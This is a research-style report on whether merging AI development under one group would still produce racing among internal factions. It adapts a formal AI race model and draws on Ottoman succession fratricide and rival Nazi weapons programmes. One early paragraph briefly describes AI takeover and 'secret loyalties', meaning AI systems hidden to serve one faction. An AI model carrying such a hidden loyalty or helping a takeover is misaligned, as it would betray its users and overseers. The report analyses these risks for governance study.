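# Factional Rivalry Inside a Single Group That Controls Advanced AI

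## The question and a simple model of a race

Factional rivalry is competition for power, resources or survival among people who rule together. It occurs in royal courts, single-party states, armies and large companies. It matters for AI because some plans would put the most advanced AI under a single government, company or committee, partly so that the developer has nobody to race against. But members of the group in charge might still hurry, hide things from one another and skip safety work, for much the same reasons that separate companies do.

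Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss the claim in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Competing projects have a reason to move fast, which may be strong enough that safety suffers, and merging them would seem to remove that reason. But Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside the single project might race one another, and that government rules might slow separate projects down without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety, because a company with rivals has reason to look for faults in their systems, to publish safety research so as to seem responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. They conclude that one project would mean less racing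 among Western developers, "but maybe not a lot less".

They are even less sure how centralising would affect the race with China. A centralised project (one that replaces a country's or an alliance's competing developers) would pool computing power and might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause. But China might centralise in response, bureaucracy might cancel the gain, and it would be awkward for a project founded to beat China to stop at the critical moment. They tentatively guess that centralising would do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power. They say this guess could be wrong if regulation of separate companies fails, if China can't keep up, or if only a single project could protect its models from theft. They mention racing between teams inside the project in one sentence of their discussion of race dynamics, and they don't estimate how much it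 would matter.

In this report, a controlling group is the people who jointly hold power over a state, a company or an AI project and who in practice answer to no one else. A faction is a person, agency or alliance inside that group that competes with the others for power, resources or survival. The group may also have an arbiter, which is a ruler or body above the factions that can divide resources among them, settle their disputes and punish them. A dictator is an example, and so is a company's board if it can actually dismiss the executives. Race dynamics means competition in which each party gives up safety, openness or checking to avoid losing to another. A race is external when its parties are separate companies or states.

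Two outcomes make such races worth worrying about. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power that humans can no longer take back. The usual fear concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize power over a country or the world. A secret loyalty could help them: a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its official users. Forethought connects racing with both dangers, since precautions against either cost time and money, and a project in a hurry has little to spare. (People disagree about whether a human takeover would at least put an end to the race.)

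### A race among n teams

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

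A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ widely in ability, and skimping on safety does little to help a team win. When μ is close to zero, the least careful team wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

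Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem, so we look for a safety level s that no team would want to leave if the others stayed there (a Nash equilibrium). If every team chooses s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to the team, since the AI works with probability s, while a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is s·e, so the higher chance of winning gains the team ε·s·e/μ.

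The loss comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the team's expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s·e/μ = 1/n, and therefore

s = μ/(n·e),

with 1 as the ceiling. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(n·e), or zero once μ is at least as large as n·e. This agrees with the solution in the paper. There is an independent check too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, built a model of two states in which luck also affects who wins. With luck switched off, their expression for safety reduces to μ/(2e), which is the same formula for n = 2.

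### From companies to factions

Armstrong and colleagues had separate development teams in mind. The algebra doesn't require the teams to belong to separate organisations, but applying it to a single controlling group, with n as the number of factions and e as how bad each would consider another's success, goes beyond their paper and needs its own defence.

When μ is 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole gap in ability between the least and most able teams. Two hostile firms (e = 1) then choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If they merge and the merged project splits into four factions, each half as hostile as the firms were (e = 0.5), the risk is still 50%. If the merger leaves only two factions with an enmity of 0.25, n·e is 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If it produces four factions as hostile as the firms were, the risk is 75%, which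 is higher than before the merger.

The same cases carry different risks when the teams know something about capabilities. The risks below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 1.

| Case | n·e | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four factions, e = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
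| Two factions, e = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| Four factions, e = 1 | 4 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

When nobody knows any capabilities, merging helps only if n·e falls. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging because they expect both numbers to fall, since there are fewer teams and a joint project builds trust. That is plausible where the losing side keeps its jobs, its pay and some of the credit, but much less so in a group that settles its quarrels by purge, meaning that it dismisses, imprisons or kills members. A purge removes a rival, which lowers n, but the survivors see what happens to losers, which raises e. With four factions and an enmity of 0.25, n·e is 1 and the risk is zero. If one faction is purged and enmity among the remaining three rises to 0.75, the risk becomes 56%. For an official who expects to be shot if a rival wins, e is close to 1 almost by definition, because he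 expects to die whether the rival wins safely or the race ends in disaster.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for a real project. They also depend heavily on setting μ at 1. At μ = 2, even the two hostile firms would take full precautions if they knew nothing about their capabilities. The model is useful because it gives us a question to ask about any plan for merging, which is how much the people inside would mind losing to each other.

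### What rivals know about one another

The race is safest when neither faction knows anything about either side's strength, though that is a strange assumption for people who share a building. In the table, the two mildly hostile factions run no risk when neither knows anything, a 47% risk when each knows only its own strength, and a 23% risk when each knows both. When each knows only its own strength, a faction that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking chances, and sometimes both are weak. When all strengths are public, the danger comes from a close second. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger from added knowledge the curse of too much information. They found public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge when rivals are bitter and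 skill counts for a good deal, but it can be safer when rivals are milder and skill counts for little.

Later models narrowed this finding. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added a term for decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. Ignorance was still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety no longer secures a narrow lead, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

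A more serious limitation is that the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop, under a risk of disaster that would finish both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a definite point beyond which the technology does not advance in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns of the other's stop slowly enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both race forever, and disaster is then certain. If trust is low enough, meaning that each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm before it does good, because a firm that expects to learn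 quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to wait and stop second.

Two months later, the same two economists modeled firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). In their model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and in a middle range either behavior can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

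These results can be reconciled because knowing a rival's strength is dangerous in a race where everyone moves once, whereas seeing a rival's conduct helps when one can respond to it. Factions usually can respond, since they sit on the same committees and may read the same reports. This makes them better placed than two companies, and much better placed than two hostile states. But the advantage depends on trust, and there is little trust in a group that has just been through a purge.

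Results from human subjects are less reassuring. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched participants in pairs for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or drawing the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players behaved no more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind had a similar effect, though the statistical evidence for it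 was weaker. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. Still, the findings suggest that people who watch a rival closely may copy unsafe choices as readily as safe ones.

### What changes inside one group

The model leaves out several things that a controlling group has and a market lacks, most importantly an arbiter. A ruler or a board can order every faction to keep the same precautions, whereas the competing firms in the model answer to nobody. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much such an order might reduce the risk. Gan models three companies in the period between AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability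 of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so only the size of the contrast is informative, and it shrinks if racing is less dangerous than assumed. A single company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves far less, because its rivals slow down only partially.

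The best argument for expecting a merger to work is that an arbiter can bind all the factions at once. This argument depends on the arbiter wanting calm, but some rulers have a reason to keep the contest going. They practise counterbalancing, which means setting armed forces or agencies against one another so that none can overthrow the ruler.

Factions also share one pool of money, chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modeling this. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would also strike a firm that stayed out, so it may as well take part and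 hope to win. A project that split its computing budget among four feuding teams could behave in much the same way. Unlike a firm in the model, though, a faction can take its rival's share of the pool by persuading the arbiter, so budget meetings may matter more than the research. Such a project would probably produce hurried demonstrations, timed to suit the arbiter's schedule.

Sharing results should work in the opposite direction. Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. A single project with one model and one body of code looks a little like that, but Gan's result applies to a contest over who arrives first. If the factions are competing for command of the project, for the loyalty of the model or for their own safety, sharing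 code does not remove what they are competing for.

Shared code also makes the factions similar in ability, which can make a race harder to avoid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival states, models each state as choosing either to pause or to race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly equal, a race is the only stable outcome unless they consider losing control bad enough. If they do, other outcomes become possible: both pause, both would pause if they could trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The preprint allows a catastrophe to be worse than victory is good, which corresponds to a low e in the 2013 model because losing to a rival then matters little by comparison. Enmity has a similar effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, in which a moderately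 hostile laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Finally, a team in the 2013 model can win by being more capable or less careful. Inside a group, a faction can also win by denouncing its rival to the arbiter, taking its staff or sabotaging its tests. This could make factions either more or less careful. Fear of exposure could keep a faction careful, much as Forethought hopes that companies will scrutinise each other's systems. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals that even rely on the threat of sabotage, in the form of attacks on data centres, to keep the United States and China cooperating over AI. But a faction that expects to be denounced has a strong reason to hide its failures, because its rival could use an honest report of a fault against it. The models cannot show which effect is larger, though historical cases might.

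### Tests for a historical case

A case of rivalry under one authority counts as race dynamics only if it passes certain tests. The first concerns what the rivals competed for and what the losers lost. These stakes are the closest we can get to measuring e from history. A director who loses a contract but keeps his institute loses much less than one who goes to prison.

The next sign is haste, meaning that the rivalry brings forward a launch, a decision or a deadline without the work itself requiring it. Rivalry does not always have this effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may also hold back and let a rival do the experimenting. Haste is not enough by itself, because people sometimes just work harder. The factions must also give something up for speed, so the remaining signs are secrecy, where they keep results or faults from one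 another or from the arbiter, and skipped checks, where they drop tests, overrule inspectors or get rid of critics. Secrecy matters because it leaves people who might have objected unable to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about competition between states, where racing is likely to promote secrecy and secrecy makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

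The hardest test is whether an outside cause would explain the same behaviour. A state at war hurries whether or not its ministers get on, and most of the famous technical projects of the last century were undertaken with a foreign enemy in mind, so haste is weak evidence of an internal race. Secrecy is better evidence, depending on who the information was hidden from. An external race gives people a reason to hide their work from the enemy, but no obvious reason to hide a failed test from their own superiors, duplicate a colleague's programme out of spite, or have a competent engineer arrested. Behaviour that weakens the group against its outside rival is hard to explain as a response to that rival. Cutting corners just before a budget decision or a succession, when nothing has changed abroad, can also suggest an internal race.

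## Ottoman succession: princes competing for one throne

Before 1617, any son of the Ottoman sultan could succeed him. *Qaytbay's Diplomatic Dilemma* (Hattox, 2002) describes how this worked. Princes learned to govern by running provinces from adolescence. When the sultan died, the son who first reached the capital and won over the leading officials took the throne and had his brothers killed. The practice of killing brothers went back to Bayezid I, who had his brother Yakup murdered after their father died at Kosovo in 1389. Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople, made it law to avoid unrest, and religious scholars endorsed it.

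The reason for the law was that killing the losers kept the empire in one piece and left the winner with no brothers to lead a revolt. Turkic dynasties had traditionally divided territory among relatives, and after Bayezid I was defeated and captured in 1402, his sons fought one another for more than ten years. But the law also meant that every prince knew years in advance that he would be killed if he lost.

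This put enmity close to its maximum of 1. The closest equivalent to the race model's disaster was a civil war that broke up the empire. For a prince who expected to be strangled if his brother took the throne, his brother's orderly accession was no better than such a war, and may well have been worse, since a prince could survive a civil war. Having no ambition didn't protect him, because the law allowed the winner to kill harmless brothers as well as dangerous ones. Nobody was left to restrain the rivals, because the sultan was the arbiter among his sons and the contest began when he died.

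### The race of 1481

Mehmed II died at Gebze, near Istanbul, on 3 May 1481, soon after setting out on campaign. He left two sons, each with a faction at court. Bayezid, in his early thirties, governed Amasya in northern Anatolia, and Cem, who was 21, governed Karaman in the south from Konya. According to *Bayezid II*, an article in the Turkish TDV encyclopedia of Islam, the grand vizier, Karamanî Mehmed Pasha, favoured Cem. İshak Pasha, who was in charge of Istanbul, supported Bayezid, as did two of Bayezid's sons-in-law, one of whom commanded the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. A reference article from EBSCO describes the contest as partly a continuation of an older quarrel between Karamanî Mehmed and İshak, a former grand vizier.

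Custom required the grand vizier to conceal a sultan's death until an heir arrived. In 1451 officials kept the death of Mehmed's father secret while a messenger fetched Mehmed from his province, and he took power fifteen days later. When Mehmed died in 1481, the grand vizier Karamanî Mehmed tried the same, but there were two heirs, Bayezid and Cem, and messengers set out for both. Bayezid's partisans intercepted the courier to Cem, whose seat was somewhat nearer the capital.

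The Janissaries discovered the secret, rioted in Istanbul, killed the grand vizier, Karamanî Mehmed, and demonstrated in the streets for Bayezid. İshak Pasha put Bayezid's son Korkud on the throne to hold it for his father, and repeatedly wrote to Bayezid urging him to hurry. Hattox suggests that İshak was anxious not to be killed as Karamanî Mehmed had been.

Bayezid heard the news on 7 May and left with 4,000 horsemen. By the encyclopedia's dates, he reached the shore opposite Istanbul on 21 May, and the imperial council announced the next day that Korkud had given up the throne to him. (Hattox puts the accession at about 26 May, and an early Ottoman chronicler puts it at 18 May.) By the time the council met, it had little left to decide. To pay for his support, Bayezid then gave 3,000 silver coins to each of the household troops, raised the Janissaries' wages, and granted villages to viziers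 and commanders. He later returned religious endowments that his father had taken over to increase the state's revenue.

Cem had lost the race but still had an army. He occupied Bursa, the old Ottoman capital, minted coins in his own name, and proposed that the brothers divide the empire. Bayezid answered that the sultanate could not be divided. He defeated Cem at Yenişehir around 20 June. Cem fled through Syria to Cairo, where the Mamluk sultan sheltered him, and returned in 1482 for a second attempt, which also failed. He then took refuge with the Knights of St John on Rhodes, who sent him to France. He remained in European hands until he died at Naples in 1495, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jem Solṭān* recounts.

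Officials who had backed the wrong prince were in danger too. Bayezid later executed Gedik Ahmed Pasha, one of the empire's best generals, on a charge of favouring Cem, although Gedik Ahmed had fought against Cem for Bayezid. Viziers and soldiers could expect promotion if their prince won and had good reason to fear for their lives if he lost.

### From killing princes to confining them

The most extreme use of the law came in January 1595, when Mehmed III took the throne and had nineteen brothers strangled, some of them small children. There had been no race for the throne, because by then the sultans were sending only the eldest son to a province, which left the younger brothers with no troops and no realistic chance of winning. The killings show that the stakes were still high, but they are not evidence of haste. A dynasty could evidently stop the race by arming only one prince and still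 kill the others.

The dynasty moved away from this practice partly by accident. Mehmed III died in 1603, and his son Ahmed I, who was thirteen and had no children, let his brother Mustafa live. When Ahmed died in 1617, leading figures at court passed over his young sons and enthroned Mustafa. In time it became the rule that the oldest man in the dynasty succeeded. The other princes lived under guard in a part of the palace later called the kafes, or cage.

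Wars between princes largely ended because a confined prince had no province, revenue or army to fight with. He also had a reason to wait, since losing no longer meant certain death and he might still inherit the throne. But the change was slower than the date 1617 suggests. Osman II had a brother killed in 1621, and Murad IV had several killed in the 1630s.

Sultans did not become secure either. Competition for power had passed from the princes to the people around them, and between 1618 and 1648 soldiers and court factions deposed sultans four times, including Mustafa twice. They could choose replacements from the confined princes, who had no following of their own and would owe the throne to whoever released them.

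The new system also made sultans less competent, because the dynasty protected itself from its princes by making sure they learned very little about ruling. New sultans had previously governed a province in most cases and often commanded troops, but a prince raised in confinement might have done neither. Süleyman II became sultan in 1687 after about four decades of confinement. Many people at the time thought Mustafa I was mentally unfit to rule. The cage alone does not explain the empire's later troubles, since grand viziers did much of the governing and some did it well.

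### The crown prince problem

Naming an heir is a risky way for a ruler to avoid all this, as Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability*. If nobody knows who will rule next, officials can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after the ruler dies, so they prepare for a fight and may even strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem. Naming an heir calms the officials, but it gives the heir a motive to remove the ruler, and he gathers followers because everyone expects him to take over. The political scientist John Herz described this danger in 1952 as the crown prince problem.

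The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, deals with both. Everyone knows who is next, and a son is normally young enough to wait for his father to die. A brother about the ruler's age may never reign unless he acts soon.

Where the losers of a succession die, favouring one heir also gives the others a motive to act early, as happened at the end of Bayezid II's reign. Bayezid wanted his son Ahmed to succeed him, and Ahmed's brothers expected to die when he took over. Selim, the most warlike of them, asked for a province closer to the capital, and when his father refused he marched towards Edirne in June 1511. Bayezid gave him a better province and promised not to enthrone Ahmed. The truce soon collapsed, and Selim attacked his father and lost. Bayezid then summoned Ahmed to Istanbul, but the Janissaries, who didn't want Ahmed, rioted. They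 later forced Bayezid to accept Selim as their commander, and in April 1512 Bayezid abdicated. He died within a month, possibly of poison. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Montesquieu's similar argument that contenders who expect prison or death if they fail have "a far greater incentive to ambition".

Bayezid has also long been suspected of hastening the death of his own father, Mehmed II. The historian Franz Babinger first blamed Venice for poisoning Mehmed and later blamed Bayezid. Kaçar (2022), in *Joos van Ghistele Seyahatnamesinde (1491) Sultan II. Mehmed'in Ölümü*, reviews the dispute and finds the surviving evidence too limited to settle it. The usual explanation is gout, and bad medicine is another possibility.

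Tullock's argument can be tested on a much larger scale with data that Kokkonen and Sundell collected on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The data cover only Christian monarchies, so they exclude the Ottomans.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
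|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election, usually by a small elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Seniority, with brothers before sons | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

These raw figures could be misleading because primogeniture spread over centuries in which much else changed. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used Cox models, which estimate the risk that a monarch still on the throne will lose it at a given point in his reign. Controlling only for the date, they found that this risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. When they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was still 63% lower. A stricter model compared each state only with itself at other times, which removes any lasting differences between states. In that model the risk was 66% lower, or 79% with an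 older and narrower list of depositions. The risk was highest under seniority, so they concluded that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one close to his own age.

The strongest doubt is whether primogeniture itself kept kings in power, since a king powerful enough to impose it may have been powerful enough to keep his throne anyway. Only twelve of the states changed their succession rule during the period, and comparing each state before and after the change doesn't remove the problem, because the king's power may have grown at the same time. Kokkonen and Sundell also report that monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to be deposed as those whose sons did. This fits Tullock's argument but is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who overthrow a king seldom crown his son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that the measure may be circular.

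*Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) compares more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs over the same eight centuries and disputes the belief that European rulers were exceptionally secure. It looks for an explanation in marriage and inheritance norms, whereas earlier work stressed formal political institutions. The comparison within Europe still holds, but Wang's work is a reason not to treat a European succession law as the only way to achieve stable rule. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) finds that in 27 European monarchies, living relatives lowered a monarch's overall risk of deposition. Male relatives mainly protected him against challengers from outside the family, and they also made civil war less likely. If the same held in Istanbul, a sultan who killed his brothers also lost some of the people most likely to defend him.

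Primogeniture had a drawback similar to that of the cage, because it chose rulers by birth order rather than ability. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, and the pattern reversed only later. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers tended to produce adult rulers who were better prepared for battle.

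### Foreign enemies and the Ottoman throne

The haste and secrecy in 1481 came from the rule of succession, under which a few days' delay could get a prince killed. The Ottomans also had many foreign enemies, and historians still disagree about whether Mehmed's last campaign was aimed at the Mamluks, Rhodes or Italy, but none of those enemies was competing to become sultan.

The contest also damaged the empire abroad. Ottoman troops had captured Otranto, in southern Italy, in August 1480, and Gedik Ahmed was raising reinforcements for them when Mehmed died. Bayezid needed the general against Cem and then refused to let him return to Italy. The garrison surrendered in September 1481. For years afterwards Bayezid paid the Knights of St John 40,000 ducats annually to keep Cem in custody, and he was wary of war in Europe while his brother was alive. The princes' rivalry weakened the empire again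 in 1511, when Korkud left his province for one he preferred and gave an opening to a rebel who wanted to bring Anatolia under the shah of Iran. Ahmed failed to put down the revolt, which improved Selim's chances of the throne.

The threat of foreign attack can explain part of the secrecy. The political scientist Jørgen Møller writes in OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) that successions in Europe led to international as well as civil wars. A vizier therefore had good reason to hide a sultan's death from Venice or Cairo. But the foreign threat does not explain why the courier to Cem, the dead sultan's son and one of his provincial governors, was stopped.

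## Nazi Germany: rival rocket and reactor programmes

The Ottoman princes fought over the throne after the only man who could restrain them had died, whereas Adolf Hitler was alive and able to settle any dispute among his subordinates but seldom did. By 1938 no institution in the state could restrain him. In *Working Towards the Führer*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) writes that Hitler disliked documents, chaired no formal committees after his first years in power and let his cabinet stop meeting. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, Hitler's only link with the ministries, wrote to Hitler's adjutant begging for an audience because urgent business had been piling up for nearly seven weeks.

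Hitler also gave particular tasks to special commissioners who answered directly to him, while ministries and party offices kept similar duties. When the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, tried to unify the administration, Hitler undermined him. Several offices could therefore claim the same work, and often only Hitler had the authority to choose between them.

### Working towards the Führer

In February 1934 Werner Willikens, an official in the food ministry, gave a routine speech about how to serve Hitler. He said the Führer (leader) could hardly order everything he meant to do, so it was everyone's duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. He added that anyone who guessed wrong would soon notice, but anyone who guessed right would one day find that their work had become law.

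Kershaw uses the phrase to explain why Nazi policy grew steadily more extreme without detailed orders from above. Hitler's aims were broad: racial purity, an empire in the east, a Germany without Jews. Subordinates gained nothing by holding back, but one who pursued these aims further than his rivals could usually count on approval, unless his timing was bad, and might win a more powerful post.

Two Nazi governors in annexed Poland, Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau, show the effect. Hitler asked only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. They competed to report it first, allegedly against Hitler's wishes. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials feared the secret would get out and thought Hitler should decide. Greiser replied that he did not need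 to ask Hitler again, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. By then Greiser had recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, the Nazi party's police and concentration camp organisation, that 100,000 Jews be killed.

This is better evidence of an internal race than most wartime haste, because neither a foreign enemy nor Hitler had set the pace. The rivals were competing for standing with one man, much as officials under Mao later did, and other people died as a result.

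Historians disagree about whether Hitler arranged such contests. On the older view, he deliberately divided his subordinates as a form of counterbalancing. Kershaw denies that this was a systematic policy. He argues that Hitler believed in struggle and preferred to wait for a winner, and that taking sides would have risked his reputation for infallibility. But Kershaw accepts that Hitler watched for any growth in his favourites' power that might weaken his own, which fits the older view, as does the treatment of Frick. This is part of a larger dispute about how far Hitler's intentions, rather than the regime's structure, explain what the regime did. *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich*, in Times Higher Education, praises Kershaw's later biography of Hitler for combining the two explanations.

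The answer matters for anyone designing a single project. A better-intentioned arbiter would end a rivalry that depended on a dictator's scheming, but one that grew out of his reluctance to make hard choices could return under someone who meant no harm.

### The army's rocket and the air force's flying bomb

The German army's V-2, the first ballistic missile, was a liquid-fuelled rocket that carried a one-ton warhead and hit its target faster than sound. The air force's V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft. It carried a similar warhead and was far cheaper and simpler, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The two services cooperated at first, and in 1937 they opened a joint research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast.

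The best account of how they became competitors is *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, by the Smithsonian historian Michael Neufeld. It uses the rocket programme's own papers to correct the memoirs of Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran it. Every weapons programme needed steel, skilled workers and a place on the official priority list. In July 1940 this list had two levels. The services put so many contracts in the top level that it meant little, so officials divided it and put a "special level" above it, and in early 1941 they added another above that. Hitler disliked hard choices, and adding a level was easier than demoting anyone. By February 1941 everything below the top two levels was meaningless. In 1942 Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, created another level.

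Programmes could promise early results to help keep a high priority. In September 1939, days after the war began, the army's commander-in-chief declared the rocket especially urgent without consulting Hitler. In return, he wanted it ready by September 1941 rather than 1943. The army was already building a factory at Peenemünde to mass-produce a missile that had never flown, and now had to finish the factory faster. That November, during a severe ammunition shortage, Hitler cut the programme's steel allowance by two thirds. Neufeld considers the cut perfectly valid. Hitler was also among those who questioned building a factory for an untested weapon, though he later abandoned this caution.

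Dornberger fought the cuts by claiming that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all working intensively on long-range rockets, and that Germany might lose its lead. He had no intelligence to support his belief in a large American programme. Even so, nearly everyone involved, including Hitler, seems to have accepted that there was a missile race with the United States. This makes it harder to separate an internal race from an external one. Belief in an outside rival may explain why people hurried even when the rival was largely imaginary, and a faction that needs money has a reason to believe that such a rival exists.

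When Hitler shifted resources towards the air force in June 1941, Dornberger presented the rocket as a way to take pressure off the bombers attacking England. Until then he had mostly described it as a weapon against targets such as airfields and warehouses, but now he proposed using it to terrorise London. On 20 August he and the rocket's chief engineer, Wernher von Braun, showed Hitler a film about it. Hitler called the missile revolutionary and said that Germany must launch hundreds of thousands a year. The planners worked out that this would take the country's entire aircraft industry. They eventually settled on 5,000 a year, and nobody told Hitler. More than three weeks after the meeting, Speer's predecessor as armaments minister was still threatening to ask Hitler to stop construction at Peenemünde, and seemed to know little about Hitler's recent order backing the programme.

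The air force tried to expose the weakness of the army's missile. In March 1942 it asked for a theoretical study of the missile's value, but Hitler refused. A competent study might have shown that a small number of rockets with ordinary explosives could never justify the effort of developing them, which Neufeld thinks should have been clear from the start. Rivals can be useful critics, but the air force needed Hitler's permission for the study. That spring it began work on the V-1, partly out of annoyance that the army "was beginning to fly".

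### Building both weapons

The V-2's first two test launches failed in the summer of 1942. Before the third, Dornberger warned his staff that Hitler, Speer and the army's own leaders were all losing faith. On 3 October the missile flew 190 kilometres. Hitler approved mass production in December, although many more tests failed that winter. Speer put Gerhard Degenkolb, an organiser of locomotive production, in charge of a committee to plan production. Weapons and Warfare reports that Degenkolb brought the target of 300 missiles a month forward from January 1944 to October 1943. He also wanted 900 a month by December 1943, instead of the planned 600 by July 1944.

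On 26 May 1943 a commission of senior figures came to Peenemünde to compare the V-1 with the army's V-2. It decided that both should go ahead as planned, which Neufeld calls a "non-decision", typical of how rival groups in the regime compromised. The comparison may never have been serious. Five months earlier Speer had dismissed the idea that the V-1 threatened the V-2, and Neufeld suspects that the commission was meant to protect Speer from criticism. A week after the visit Speer gave the V-2 top priority, and by 11 June his ministry was reporting that Hitler had ranked it above all other armaments.

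The rocket's design was far from settled. Its engine fed in fuel through eighteen small injectors because the engineers had lacked the time to perfect one large one. In training launches over Poland in the winter of 1943–44, missiles often broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere. A report in German History in Documents and Images' *Wunderwaffen* (1943) shows that British air intelligence had already guessed in June 1943 that the technicians would prefer to wait until at least the following year to use the rocket, while Hitler reportedly wanted to use it within months. The attacks on London and Paris began in September 1944. Neufeld thinks that if the factory had opened earlier, it would only have produced a defective weapon.

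### The SS and the prisoners

Dornberger complained in his memoirs about SS interference, but he had helped to bring the SS in. After Himmler first visited Peenemünde in December 1942, Dornberger tried twice to use Himmler's influence to get another meeting with Hitler. The second time, he wanted more factory capacity for electronics and said openly that the radar programme would have to suffer. Himmler soon used an unproven accusation of anti-Nazi activity to have the army's commander at Peenemünde temporarily removed.

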